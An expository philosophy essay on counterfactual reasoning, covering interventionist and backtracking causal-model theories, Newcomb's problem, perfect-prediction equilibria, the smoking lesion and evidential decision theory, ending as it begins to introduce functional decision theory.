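The interventionist theory clearly doesn't cover everything people mean by counterfactuals. In *Causal Models and the Logic of Counterfactuals*, Vandenburgh points out that it can't account for a remark like "if Bob had shot, Anne would have blown the whistle". Suppose Anne in fact stayed silent and nobody shot. Setting B (Bob shoots) to 1 leaves A (Anne blows the whistle) at 0, so the remark comes out false, even though Bob shoots only when he hears the whistle. If Anne did blow the whistle, "if Bob had not shot, Anne would still have blown it" comes out true, but only because she actually blew it. Time travel aside, a backward counterfactual is true on this theory only if its consequent is already true.

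The same thing happens when two events have a common cause. Eric Hiddleston's example, which the *Counterfactuals* entry discusses, is a cannon that produces a flash and a bang whenever someone lights it. Nobody has lit it, but it seems true that if there had been a flash, there would have been a bang. If we set the flash by intervention, however, the cannon remains unlit and there is no bang. Pearl could reply that this is the right answer for a flash from a camera. But people who assert the conditional usually mean a flash from the cannon, and doctors and mechanics need conditionals of this kind to reason from symptoms to causes. Pearl concedes that the psychological evidence for his theory is mixed, and he relies more on its success in science and policy.

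The operation do(X = x) sets particular variables to particular values, so it also doesn't tell us how to suppose an "or" statement, such as "Bob or Chuck had not shot". Lassiter, in *Complex antecedents in causal counterfactuals*, thinks this is acceptable for some modelling purposes but not for a theory of language. Briggs (2012), in *Interventionist counterfactuals*, adds rules under which "if P or Q, then R" is true when R holds under every intervention that makes P true, every one that makes Q true, and every one that makes both true.

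Surprisingly, this means that replacing an antecedent with a logically equivalent one can change whether a counterfactual is true. In the case where both men shot, "if Bob had not shot, Dan would still have died" is true. The antecedent "if Bob had not shot and Chuck had, or if neither had" is logically equivalent to "if Bob had not shot". But with the longer antecedent, the counterfactual is false, because one of the interventions now stops both men from shooting, and Dan lives. On Lewis's theory, the two counterfactuals would have to have the same truth value.

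Modus ponens, the rule that takes us from "if P, then Q" and P to Q, also fails when Q is itself a counterfactual. Consider "if Bob had shot, then if Anne had not blown the whistle, Dan would have died". We first set B to 1, which makes Bob shoot whatever Anne does, and then set A to 0. Bob still shoots and Dan dies, so the sentence is true. Bob did in fact shoot, so by modus ponens, Dan would have died if Anne had not blown the whistle. But if we set A to 0 in the original model, neither man shoots and Dan lives. The results differ because setting B to the value it already had leaves everyone's actions unchanged but stops Bob's action from depending on Anne's.

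Tang (2022) quotes Pearl's claim that causal models without loops add no restrictions on counterfactuals beyond Lewis's. Even if the claim holds for simple sentences, it doesn't hold for Briggs's extended language, whose logic differs from all of Lewis's logics. Stern responds with a different general theory of closeness, in which modus ponens can fail even though every world is among the closest worlds to itself.

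Briggs's rules may also need revision. In another case from the *Counterfactuals* entry, a light is on when two switches are both up or both down, and both are now up. "If switch A or switch B were down, the light would be off" sounds true. But under Briggs's rules we must also consider the case where both switches are down. The light would still be on in that case, so the sentence comes out false.

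### Two questions

Woodward doesn't think it counts against interventions that they don't cover backtracking counterfactuals. In a passage that *Backtracking Counterfactuals* quotes, he says that backtracking counterfactuals are the right ones for asking how the past would have had to be different, as in diagnosis, while counterfactuals about interventions are for other questions, such as whether one thing causes another. He says the two kinds are "just different, with different truth conditions".

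This division is sensible when it is clear which question someone is asking. A mechanic looking for a fault wants to know about causes, and Carroll wants to know about effects. Someone facing Newcomb's predictor is harder to classify because, like Carroll, she is choosing what to do, but how much money she gets depends on a forecast the predictor has already made.

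## Causal models that backtrack

Some backward counterfactuals are hard to doubt. *Counterlegal dependence and causation's arrows* (Fisher 2016) gives two examples: if a certain infant were eight months older, she would have been conceived earlier, and if Scotty were in Australia now, he wouldn't have joined us for dinner in California this evening. Both are false on Pearl's theory, which makes the antecedent true by changing an equation while keeping the background variables fixed. They come out true if we instead keep every equation in the model and change the background variables until the antecedent holds.

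This is Dorr's answer to the determinism puzzle on a small scale, but there is usually more than one way to do it. If Y depends on X and on a background variable of its own, a change in either could account for a different value of Y. Theories of this kind differ mainly in their rules for choosing between such changes.

### Hiddleston's minimal changes

Hiddleston's theory, which he published in 2005, allows only the changes that the antecedent requires. Fisher sets out the definitions. We compare the actual values with alternative values that obey the same laws and make the antecedent true. A parent supports a variable's actual value if the parent's new value would have made that value less likely, with the other parents as they actually were. Then

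- a variable is a break if its value changes although no parent that supported the old value has changed, and
- a variable is intact if it keeps its value and no parent that supported that value has changed.

An alternative is minimal if it meets two conditions. First, no other alternative has only some of its breaks and no new ones. Second, among the variables that the antecedent's variables don't affect, no other alternative keeps all the same ones intact plus at least one more. A counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in every minimal alternative.

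These definitions handle the two cases that puzzled Lewis, Sue's losing bet and Jones's hat. If Sue had bet on tails, her bet would be a break. The bet didn't affect how the coin landed, so a different result would be a second, unnecessary break. So the coin would still have landed tails, and she would have won. Jones's case is different because the rain supported his wearing a hat. If the weather had been dry, the hat would be neither a break nor intact, whether or not he had it on. Both alternatives are minimal, so it is false that he would still have been wearing it.

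Hiddleston compares sets of breaks by whether one contains the other, rather than by how many breaks each has. Suppose a lamp goes dark if the power fails or if both of its bulbs burn out. The first explanation needs one break and the second needs two, but neither set contains the other, so both are minimal. "If the lamp had been dark, the power would have failed" is then false. This will seem too cautious to anyone who knows that the power fails every week and the bulbs are new. Hiddleston's laws can include probabilities, but he doesn't use them to weigh one minimal alternative against another.

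### Antecedents that the laws forbid

If no alternative obeys the laws and makes the antecedent true, then every counterfactual with that antecedent is true on Hiddleston's theory, because there are no alternatives in which the consequent could fail. Fisher argues that this is a serious flaw, using a version of Downing's story about Jim and Jack. The story has two laws: Jim never asks for help after a quarrel, and Jack helps if and only if Jim asks and they haven't quarrelled. If they had quarrelled and Jim had asked anyway, surely Jack would have refused. Hiddleston's theory implies this, but it also implies that Jack would have helped, because the first law rules out every alternative in which they quarrel and Jim asks.

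Fisher proposes backtracking where the laws allow it and weakening the laws where they don't. We give up only as much of the laws as the antecedent requires, then make minimal changes as before. Here we drop the law about Jim's pride and keep the one about Jack, so Jack refuses.

For Fisher, giving up as little as possible means keeping as many of the laws' implications as possible. Imagine a huge bomb between two straw huts, neither of which could withstand the blast. Fisher thinks that if the bomb had exploded and the first hut had somehow survived, the second would still have been destroyed. If we wrote the law as the single sentence "if the bomb explodes, both huts are destroyed" and deleted it to let the first hut survive, we would also lose the implication that the second is destroyed. Fisher keeps that implication.

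Fisher's method is subtler than an intervention, which replaces a variable's whole equation. The difference shows up in nested counterfactuals. Suppose you are holding a working flashlight that is switched off. The sentence "if I had switched it on and it had lit up, then if I had removed the batteries, it would have lit up" sounds false. But if we set the light to "on" by intervention, it no longer depends on the batteries, so the sentence is true. Fisher makes the first antecedent true without breaking any law, so the light still needs its batteries and the sentence is false.

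However, Fisher's rule backtracks whenever the laws permit, and speakers don't always mean that. In one of his own examples, a physicist who has just detected a photon says that if it had arrived a moment earlier, everyone's careers would have been made. Someone who replied that it would have been fired earlier would have misunderstood her. Fisher can handle the remark if the physicist adds "and had been fired when it was", but we understood it without the addition. Similarly, both theories imply that if Jim had asked for help, Jack would have helped, although Lewis thought that we normally say the opposite. Fisher replies that if Jim might really have asked after a quarrel, we shouldn't have counted his pride as a law. That is reasonable, but it means that we choose the reading when we choose the laws, before we apply the theory.

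### Copying the background or redrawing it

Lucas and Kemp, in *An improved probabilistic account of counterfactual reasoning*, use probabilities to relate the two worlds. Their model has a number s between 0 and 1, called stability. Writing U_j for the actual value of a background variable and U_j* for its value in the imagined world, they have

P(U_j* | U_j) = s · δ(U_j) + (1 − s) · P(U_j*),

where δ(U_j) puts all the probability on the actual value and P is the variable's ordinary distribution. In other words, each background variable has probability s of keeping its actual value, and otherwise we draw it again as if nothing had happened.

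Take Sue's bet again. With probability s, the coin lands tails as it actually did, and with probability 1 − s we toss it afresh. So if she had bet on tails, her chance of winning would have been s + (1 − s)/2. This is 1 when s is 1, 0.9 when s is 0.8, and 0.5 when s is 0. We could describe Khoo's hindsight constraint as requiring s to be 1 for a result like this one.

When s is 1 and we intervene to make the antecedent true, we get Pearl's theory. If we don't intervene, s has to be less than 1, because the same background and equations would reproduce the actual world.

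The model is crude for variables with many values. If the temperature was actually 20 degrees, the imagined temperature is either exactly 20 or a random draw from the whole year's temperatures. The draw doesn't depend on how close a temperature is to 20, so 21 degrees is more likely than 35 only if it is more common during the year.

### A probability for each change

Julius von Kügelgen, Abdirisak Mohamed and Sander Beckers remove this restriction in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, which gives the first general theory of backtracking for structural causal models. They let the modeler choose any backtracking conditional, written P_B(U* | U). For each possible actual background u, it gives a probability to each imagined background u*, and these probabilities express how close the second is to the first. Multiplying by the ordinary probability of the actual background gives a joint distribution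 over pairs of worlds:

P_B(U*, U) = P(U) · P_B(U* | U).

To evaluate a counterfactual, we then follow three steps.

1. Cross-world abduction: keep only the pairs (u*, u) in which u produces what we actually observed and u* produces the antecedent, and rescale their probabilities to add up to 1.
2. Marginalisation: add up the probabilities over u, which leaves a distribution over u* alone.
3. Prediction: solve the original equations with each u* to find how probable the consequent is.

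Unlike in Pearl's abduction step, we also reason backward from the antecedent here, treating it as something we have observed in the imagined world.

In the earlier numerical example, X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y and Z := X + Y + U_Z, and the actual background values are U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1. If Y had been 3, U_X and U_Y would have to add up to 3 instead of 2, because Y is their sum. For now, we assume that U_Z stays at −1.

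| What changes | U_X* | U_Y* | X* | Z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only U_Y | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 3 − 1 = 3 |
| Only U_X | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 3 − 1 = 4 |
| Both equally | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 + 3 − 1 = 3.5 |

Infinitely many other combinations would also work. To weigh them, von Kügelgen and colleagues use a normal distribution for each imagined background value, centred on the actual one, with variances σ_X², σ_Y² and σ_Z². A large variance means that a variable could easily have been different. The most probable way of making up the extra unit gives U_X and U_Y shares in proportion to their variances. If r = σ_X²/σ_Y², then U_X takes r/(1 + r) of it, and on average

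X* = 1 + r/(1 + r) and Z* = 3 + r/(1 + r).

With equal variances, r is 1 and Z* averages 3.5. If U_X could hardly have been different, r is close to 0 and Z* is close to 3. If U_Y could hardly have been different, r is very large and Z* approaches 4.

Pearl also gets the answer 3 by setting Y to 3. Changing only a variable's own background value has the same results as an intervention, if that value directly affects nothing else. That is why Dorr can keep the laws and still say that Smith would have died. In these terms, you and Beth disagree about the variances. You think Smith's last-moment impulse is what could easily have been different, whereas Beth thinks it is the net.

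### What counts as close

Everything now depends on P_B, so it matters what a reasonable choice would look like. The paper suggests three properties:

- Closeness: for every actual background, the most probable imagined background is that same one.
- Symmetry: P_B(u* | u) = P_B(u | u*), so a change is as probable in one direction as in the other.
- Decomposability: P_B(u* | u) is the product of separate terms P_B(u_j* | u_j), so each imagined value depends only on its own actual value.

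The normal distributions in the example have all three properties. Closeness is hard to object to, since it only rules out changing things without a reason. Decomposability is a convenient assumption when the background variables are independent to begin with. Even under this assumption, they can become dependent once we suppose the antecedent. In the example, U_X* and U_Y* have to add up to 3, so a higher value of one means a lower value of the other.

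Symmetry is harder to justify. When someone who almost never misses her train misses it, imagining that she caught it is easier than imagining a miss on a day she caught it. Lucas and Kemp's formula is asymmetric in the same way. If she catches the train 90 percent of the time, the formula gives a change from missing to catching a probability of 0.9(1 − s), and the reverse change only 0.1(1 − s).

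Von Kügelgen and colleagues also offer a more flexible formula that combines both ideas:

P_B(u* | u) ∝ P(u*)^α · exp(−β · d(u*, u)).

Here d is a distance between backgrounds. A higher α favours backgrounds that are probable in general, and a higher β favours those near the actual one. This may describe our judgments better, but we have to choose α, β and d. Lewis had to rank four criteria to get the right answer about Nixon, and we similarly risk choosing P_B to fit the answer we already wanted.

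### Causes and correlates

The three steps use the equations only to work out which values each background produces. If two models always produce the same values from the same background, they therefore give the same answer to every backtracking counterfactual, whatever P_B is. The paper illustrates this with three tiny models that share one background variable, U:

- X causes Y: X := U, Y := X.
- Y causes X: Y := U, X := Y.
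- A common cause: X := U, Y := U.

In all three, X and Y both equal U. Suppose that U is actually 0.

| Model | X, if Y had been 1 (backtracking) | X under do(Y = 1) | Y under do(X = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X causes Y | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Y causes X | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Common cause | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two interventions together distinguish the models, but the backtracking counterfactual is the same in every row. Similarly, in the numerical example, setting Y to 3 distinguishes the two versions of the equation for Z, but the three ways of backtracking give 3, 4 and 3.5 with either version.

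We can't use backtracking counterfactuals alone to tell a cause from a correlate, such as the barometer reading before a storm. The philosopher Julian Reiss had similarly argued that historians' counterfactuals backtrack, and that we can't use them to distinguish a chain of causes from a common cause.

In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) give a definition of causation that can be combined with any theory of counterfactuals, including one that allows backtracking. On their definition, A is a cause of B if both are true and there is some other truth C such that, if C had held without A, B would not have happened. A must also contain nothing superfluous.

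In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock hits first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it, but we can hold fixed the fact that his rock never hit the bottle. The bottle then survives without her throw, which makes her throw a cause. Billy's throw isn't a cause if we keep the background as it was, because Suzy would still have thrown.

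Now suppose a single background variable determines whether Suzy and Billy throw, and that the closest world where Billy doesn't throw is one where Suzy doesn't either. In that world the bottle survives, so Billy's throw counts as a cause of its shattering. Halpern and Pass note that we can avoid this result by also holding the background variable fixed, which they see as a flexible way to switch backtracking on and off. But it is very odd to count Billy's throw as a cause when his rock never touched the bottle, so the example also suggests that we should normally switch backtracking off when asking about causes.

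### Letting an equation fail

Keeping every equation limits what we can suppose. If Y := X and nothing else affects Y, we can't suppose that Y differs from X, because no background would produce that result. Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore sketch a way to include interventions. They give each variable V_i another background variable, R_i, which acts as a switch. When R_i is set to "obs", V_i follows its usual equation. When R_i is set to a number, V_i takes that number instead. An intervention is then another change in the background, and P_B represents how easily each equation could have failed.

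We can apply this to the firing squad, where Anne blew her whistle, Bob and Chuck both shot, and Dan died. Suppose P_B gives a 20 percent chance that Anne stays silent and, independently, a 5 percent chance that Bob fails to shoot no matter what Anne does. Chuck always obeys her. If Bob had not shot, would Dan still have died?

- The chance that Bob doesn't shoot is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24.
- The chance that he doesn't shoot even though Anne blows her whistle is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04.
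- So the chance that Dan would have died is 0.04/0.24, or about 17 percent.

If we swap the two figures, it rises to 79 percent. This fits Rips and Edwards's finding that people backtrack less when the links in a machine only usually work. The choice between Lewis's miracles and Dorr's altered past also becomes a matter of degree, at least within a model, though Lewis and Dorr would still disagree about how the switch came to be set differently.

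### Limiting what can change

Later authors have mostly tried to control how much backtracking the theory allows. In the numerical example, U_Z does not affect whether Y is 3, but P_B lets it vary anyway. With all three variances equal to 1, Z* has a variance of 1.5, and two-thirds of this comes from U_Z. It seems strange to be so unsure about Z when we know every actual background value and have no reason to change U_Z.

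de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, solve this by having the modeler list the background variables that may change, which they call the scope. The others keep their actual values. For our example, this has simple results:

- If only U_Y may change, Z* is exactly 3.
- If only U_X may change, Z* is exactly 4.
- If both may change, P_B has to divide the change between them.
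- If only U_Z may change, Y can't be 3, so the counterfactual has no answer.

The scope serves much the same purpose as Khoo's list of salient facts. It also makes a modeler's assumptions easier to see than a set of variances would. But de Aguas and Jullum stress that data generally can't determine how to pair actual backgrounds with imagined ones, and they recommend checking how much the answers change under different pairings.

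Other methods pick out particular backgrounds. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, report that Kladny and colleagues (2024) choose the single most probable one, while Hao and colleagues (2024) allow only as much backtracking as necessary. Liu and colleagues consider cases where the observations don't reveal the actual background. They start with the probabilities of the backgrounds that could have produced the observations, then move each background to the nearest one that makes the antecedent true. This keeps the average squared distance as small as possible.

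For example, if we had observed only that Y was 2, X could have had any value, with an average of 1. To make Y equal 3, the method adds half a unit to each possible value of U_X and half a unit to the matching value of U_Y. If we had observed all three variables, the method would give Z* = 3.5. Another version of the method keeps the imagined background variables independent of one another, but it is harder to compute.

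This avoids choosing P_B, but we still have to choose how to measure distance. If we measured U_X in units half the size, every change in it would count as twice as large, and the answer would drop from 3.5 to 3.2. Liu and colleagues accept that preferring the smallest change is a modelling choice that doesn't follow from keeping the equations.

### Explaining a result and changing it

Von Kügelgen and colleagues propose using their theory to explain the outputs of machine-learning systems. If a program rejected a loan application, for example, they would ask what the applicant would most probably have been like if the program had approved it. This is a diagnostic question, and its answer describes an applicant who could actually exist.

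They don't recommend the same method for telling her how to get the loan. If she is to raise her income by $5,000, she needs to know what else that would change, such as her savings. They say we should treat a change made from outside as an intervention. The backtracking answer might be that she would have started her career ten years earlier. That could explain the refusal well, but she can't do anything about it now.

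## Choosing by backtracking counterfactuals

The loan applicant can't go back and start her career earlier, so the backtracking answer gives her nothing to act on. Someone facing Newcomb's predictor can't change yesterday's forecast either, but some philosophers think this person should still base the choice on what the forecast would have been if they took one box. Terence Horgan defended this view in *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981), using Lewis's own framework for counterfactuals.

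### Keeping the predictor right

Lewis allowed that some contexts call for backtracking, and Horgan argued that Newcomb's problem is one of them. He wrote that when we backtrack here, the predictor's correctness is "a more important parameter of similarity" than a perfect match with the actual past.

Suppose you take one box and find the million. According to Lewis, the million would still have been there if you had taken both boxes. On Horgan's standard, the closest world where you take both has a slightly different past, in which the predictor foresaw this and left the opaque box empty. So if you had taken both, you would have got only $1,000.

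Horgan still needed a reason to use his standard when making a choice. Craig (1987), in *Divine Foreknowledge and Newcomb's Paradox*, explains that Horgan's reason was that you are almost certain the prediction is right even before you have any idea what you will do. Horgan concluded that, when deciding, you should ignore possible worlds where the predictor is wrong. In the remaining worlds, you get $1,000,000 for taking one box and $1,000 for taking both.

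Craig compares this with John Ferejohn's way of drawing up the payoffs:

| | The forecast is right | The forecast is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither act is better in both columns. If the forecast is 99 percent likely to be right whatever you do, the expected values are the same as in the earlier backtracking calculation, and taking one box is much better. But a two-boxer will say these columns are the wrong things to hold fixed, because the contents of the box are settled and your choice now determines whether the forecast was right.

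Horgan's view doesn't require your choice to cause anything in the past. Dorst gives an example of counterfactual dependence without causation. If you go to the zoo today, then a year ago you were a year away from going to the zoo, and if you stay at home, you weren't. But this example describes the past only in terms of what happened later. Whether a box contains money is a different kind of fact, so Horgan has to rely on the link between the forecast and whatever led to your choice.

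Dorst thinks the predictor's reliability provides that link. He argues that you could hardly be confident that she is right about you if she were wrong in many nearby worlds. If she is right in all of them, taking one box is the better choice even under Gibbard and Harper's formula. That seems correct, but Lewis can accept that she is right in most nearby worlds and still say that she is wrong in the closest world where you choose differently.

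### A stalemate over standards

Isaac Levi objected that the predictor's forecasts could usually be right without making one box the better bet. Suppose that in a million forecasts, she forecast one box 10 times and was right 9 times. She forecast both boxes the other 999,990 times and was right 90 percent of the time, so 99,999 people took one box and got nothing. One-boxers won about $90 on average, while two-boxers won about $1,001. Horgan replied by adding to the problem the condition that almost everyone who took one box got the million and almost everyone who took both got $1,000. Craig points out that Nozick's original version already included this condition.

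Ellery Eells objected that Horgan's argument was circular. He argued that to be certain of the predictor's accuracy independently of your act, you must already assume that she would have been right whichever act you chose. Horgan answered that he meant only the weaker claim that your certainty doesn't rest on any belief about which act you will choose.

This reply matters because Horgan can't dismiss worlds merely for being unlikely to be actual. Once you are sure that you will take one box, the worlds where you take both are also unlikely, but you still need them to compare your options. He can dismiss only worlds that you could rule out before knowing what you will do, and it is not obvious why being able to rule them out then should make them irrelevant. A two-boxer can agree that the predictor almost certainly hasn't erred and add that the predictor would have erred if you had chosen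 differently.

Eells proposed a standard on which the closest world where you act differently departs from the actual one only in what your act causes. Horgan replied that this just restates the two-boxer's position. But by 1985 Horgan thought the debate had reached a "hopeless stalemate". He could ask two-boxers to defend their standard without using counterfactuals, but they could refuse and say it is simply true that, whatever is in the box, they would get $1,000 more by taking both.

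Craig thinks Horgan conceded too much. The dispute is about how to read the counterfactuals, so it is fair to ask for a defence that doesn't presuppose one reading. Horgan had imagined a version of the problem in which taking both boxes leads to the agent's death, and Craig takes this to show how badly a two-boxer's refusal could turn out. But larger stakes don't resolve the disagreement, because a two-boxer will say that the agent's fate was already settled, however much she now wishes the forecast had been different.

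### An aim without a counterfactual

Harold Noonan tries to avoid the dispute about standards. In *Two-boxing is irrational*, he lets Gibbard and Harper stipulate a forward-tracking conditional and argues that it still can't justify taking both boxes. His principle is that an aim we can state only with a counterfactual justifies an act only if, given the agent's beliefs, achieving that aim leads to another aim we can state without a counterfactual.

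For example, a businessman wants to make more than his rival would have made in his place. He can make $900,000 easily, $2 million honestly but with effort, or $3 million dishonestly. He believes his rival would have made $1 million, so his aim becomes simply to make more than $1 million. This rules out the $900,000 option but gives him no reason to choose between the other two.

Suppose someone has decided to take both boxes and wants to get more than she would by taking one. She trusts the predictor, so she believes the opaque box is empty and that she would get nothing by taking it alone. In plain terms, her aim is therefore to get more than nothing. But all her evidence about other players still suggests that if she does take one box, she will get a million. So she can't say that taking both boxes achieves this aim and taking one doesn't.

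She could answer that her aim is to get the $1,000 in the transparent box, an aim that can be stated without a counterfactual. Noonan could reply that she wants it only because it is money, and that people who leave it there end up with more money. That is true, and two-boxers accept it, but they deny that it is a reason to leave the $1,000 behind. Noonan's argument also gives no special support to backtracking counterfactuals, because it relies on what will happen *if* she takes one box, much as EDT does.

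### Granting the counterfactuals and taking both boxes

Fischer (2001), in *Newcomb's Problem*, accepts for the sake of argument that the forecast would have been different if you had chosen differently. He still recommends taking both boxes, provided the predictor is always right but could have been wrong. He argues that we can only bring about worlds that continue the actual past. Kennedy was assassinated in 1963, so every world open to us now has that assassination in its past. Similarly, if the million is in the box, every world open to you has it there, and you do best in the one where you take both boxes. The same reasoning applies if the box is empty.

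Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, challenged an earlier version of this argument. Carlson argued that if you can take an option, and a certain world would be actual if you took it, then that world is open to you, since all you have to do is take the option. So if both acts are available and the backtracking counterfactuals are true, a world with the million and a world without it are both open to you.

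Fischer replies with the example of a man who can't bring himself to pick up a snake because of a childhood trauma. If he chose to pick one up, that would show that the trauma had never happened, but it doesn't follow that a world without the trauma is open to him now.

The example shows that a true backtracking counterfactual isn't enough to make a world open to someone. But the man can't choose to pick up the snake, and Carlson was discussing options the agent can take. For those options, Fischer says you can reach a world with the actual past even though it isn't the closest world where you take the option. His advice therefore relies on a world that, given the counterfactuals he grants, would not be actual if you followed the advice. Carlson seems right to find this strange, though Fischer can insist that closeness and ability are separate.

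Carlson also argued that, on Fischer's view, the worlds open to you would depend on your choice. If you took one box, a world with the million would be open to you, and if you took both, a world without it would be. Fischer denies that his view implies this. He grants that a world with a different past *would be* open to you if you chose differently, but it doesn't follow that it *is* open to you, because which worlds are open depends on the actual past, not on what you choose.

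Fischer recommends taking one box if the predictor could not have been wrong. In *Critical Notice* (2001), he explains that only one act can then continue the actual past, so you can't hold the box's contents fixed and compare the two acts. You don't know which act is possible, but you know you are better off if the possible act is taking one box. Jordan Howard Sobel objected that someone who knows that one of two doors is sealed can only wonder which door she will leave by. Fischer answered that she can still ask which door it would be rational to choose, and so can make a choice without having alternatives.

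### Players who foresee each other

The philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy and the computer scientist Ghislain Fourny have applied backtracking choice to games. Most game theory tests whether a player could do better by changing her strategy while everyone else's stays the same. In *Extending quantum theory with AI-assisted deterministic game theory*, Pauschitz, Moseley and Fourny (2026) instead assume that players predict each other correctly in every possible world. So if one player had decided differently, the others would have predicted that decision, even though her decision doesn't cause their predictions.

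*Contingent Free Choice* (2019) defines a *perfect prediction equilibrium* as the only outcome that is "immune to its prediction", meaning that players who know it in advance still play towards it. One example is a small game about a promise, to which we can add simple payoffs. If Peter refuses to trust Mary, both get 0. If he trusts her, she can keep her promise, and both get 1, or break it, and she gets 2 while he loses 1.

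The usual method works back from the last move. Once Peter has trusted her, Mary does better by breaking her promise. Peter expects this and refuses, so both get 0. With perfect prediction, we check each outcome by supposing that both players foresee it:

- If they foresee that Peter trusts Mary and she breaks her promise, he refuses. This outcome therefore can't happen.
- If they foresee that Peter refuses, he does better to trust her, because the only remaining result of doing so is that she keeps her promise.
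- If they foresee that Peter trusts Mary and she keeps her promise, he is content to trust her. Mary believes that he would have refused if she were going to break it, so she compares 1 with 0 and keeps it.

The last outcome is the equilibrium. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) proves Dupuy's conjecture that there is always exactly one such equilibrium, and that no other outcome is better for both players. According to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019), this holds for games where players move in turn, see all earlier moves and never have tied payoffs. The corresponding equilibrium for games with simultaneous moves doesn't always exist.

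Mary's reasoning is harder to accept than one-boxing, because she can see that Peter has already trusted her. Viger, Hoefer and Viger (2019) discuss a similar version of Newcomb's problem in *The philosopher's paradox*, in which players look inside the opaque box before choosing. A player determined to do the opposite of the forecast always makes it wrong, so prediction can be perfect only if such players are excluded from the start.

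### A friend who can see inside

Nozick made the case for two boxes more vivid by adding a third person who can see into the opaque box from behind. Suppose she is a friend who wants you to get as much money as possible. Whether or not she sees the million, she hopes you will take both boxes, and you know this without looking. It seems irrational to ignore what you know a better-informed friend would advise.

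Craig replies that a friend who sees the million should be glad that you are going to take one box, and that it is pointless to hope for anything else. This might be right if the predictor can't be wrong. But if the predictor is right 99 percent of the time, the friend can reasonably hope that it was wrong about you. Even if she follows EDT, she wants you to take both boxes, because she can already see the million and your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there.

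One-boxers can point out that everybody gets the same advice to take both boxes, and that those who follow it usually leave with $1,000. Viger and colleagues add that the advice would suit a substitute who replaced you at the last minute, since nobody had made a forecast about her. But they argue that your own choice is part of one continuous process that began before the forecast. They compare this process to a golf swing. The follow-through comes after the ball has gone, but a golfer who plans to leave it out will hit the ball badly.

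The analogy gives good advice to someone the predictor has not yet examined. CDT also recommends becoming a one-boxer at that stage, because doing so would cause the predictor to put the million in the box. The analogy is less helpful after the examination. A golfer who has already hit the ball well should stop her swing if she can protect an injured shoulder by doing so, and two-boxers see the final choice the same way.

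### The smoking lesion

In the smoking lesion problem, a gene makes people likely to smoke and also gives them cancer. Smoking itself is harmless. You enjoy it and must decide whether to smoke without knowing whether you have the gene.

Suppose half of people have the gene, and 80 percent of those with it smoke, compared with 20 percent of those without it. Everyone with the gene gets cancer, and nobody else does. Smoking is worth 10 to you, and cancer is worth −100. The probability that you have the gene is 0.8 if you smoke and 0.2 if you abstain. The expected value of smoking is therefore 10 − 80 = −70, and that of abstaining is −20, so abstaining is the better choice under EDT. But your choice doesn't affect whether you get cancer, so you lose 10 by abstaining whether or not you have the gene.

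The backtracking reading can lead to the same advice. If you choose by "had I smoked, I would have had the gene", you give up smoking to avoid a gene that you either already have or don't. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) discusses the case alongside Newcomb's problem and attributes EDT's mistakes to its use of conditionals as counterfactuals. Replacing those conditionals with backtracking counterfactuals doesn't obviously fix those mistakes.

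### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT have a reply known as the tickle defence. The gene presumably makes people smoke by giving them an urge to smoke, and you can tell whether you have that urge. Once you know that you have it, your choice tells you nothing more about the gene:

P(gene | urge and smoking) = P(gene | urge and abstaining).

EDT then recommends smoking. But people don't always know their own motives, and the gene might affect choices in ways they can't detect. The defence can also undermine the case for one-boxing. If the predictor relied only on a state of mind that you can observe in yourself, your choice would give you no further evidence about her forecast, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes.

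The defence helps less if you choose by backtracking. Even if you know you have the urge, you can still reason that if you had abstained, you would have had neither the urge nor the gene. For the defence to work, you would also have to decide to hold the urge fixed.

### Where backtracking parts from EDT

EDT weights an outcome O of an act A by Pr(O | A), while a backtracking agent who uses Gibbard and Harper's formula weights it by Pr(A > O). The two theories give every act the same value if these probabilities are always equal, but they need not be.

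In the smoking case, let q be the chance that a smoker with the gene would have lacked it if she had abstained. For simplicity, let q also be the chance that an abstainer without the gene would have had it if she had smoked. Anyone who already acts against type, such as a smoker without the gene, would have had the same genes either way. If you regard yourself as a typical member of the population, then

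Pr(smoke > gene) = 0.5 + 0.4q and Pr(abstain > gene) = 0.5 − 0.4q.

| q | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (forward-tracking) | −40 | −50 |
| 0.125 | −45 | −45 |
| 0.75 (same values as EDT) | −70 | −20 |
| 1 | −80 | −10 |

The statistics determine EDT's answer but not q, which depends on which worlds count as close. A backtracker could say that if she had abstained, it would have been because she weighed the reasons differently, with the same genes. That makes q low, so she smokes. She could still take one box against a predictor who would have noticed if she weighed the reasons differently.

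*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes a link of this kind. In its model of Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision theory influences the forecast, but her act does not. A decision theory doesn't influence a gene, and this difference is a promising way to separate the two cases, but Horgan's own argument doesn't provide it. If genes matched behaviour 99 percent of the time, you could be almost certain of a match before deciding, and by his reasoning you should ignore the worlds without a match.

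EDT and backtracking also treat known facts differently. Suppose a test shows that you have the gene. EDT now recommends smoking, because abstaining can no longer be evidence that you lack it. But with q at 0.75, the backtracking formula gives smoking −90 and abstaining −40, so you abstain even though you know you will get cancer. Holding fixed everything you know would avoid this, but then Mary would break her promise once Peter had trusted her, and a player who had seen the million would take both boxes.

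## Varying the decision procedure itself

Horgan's way of backtracking doesn't easily distinguish a predictor from a gene, because both may correlate with what people do. Functional decision theory (FDT) separates them by having the agent suppose that her decision procedure gives a different answer, not only that she acts differently, and then change whatever depends on that answer. Yudkowsky and Soares set out the theory in 2017, and Levinstein and Soares (2020) defended it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

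### Two calculators

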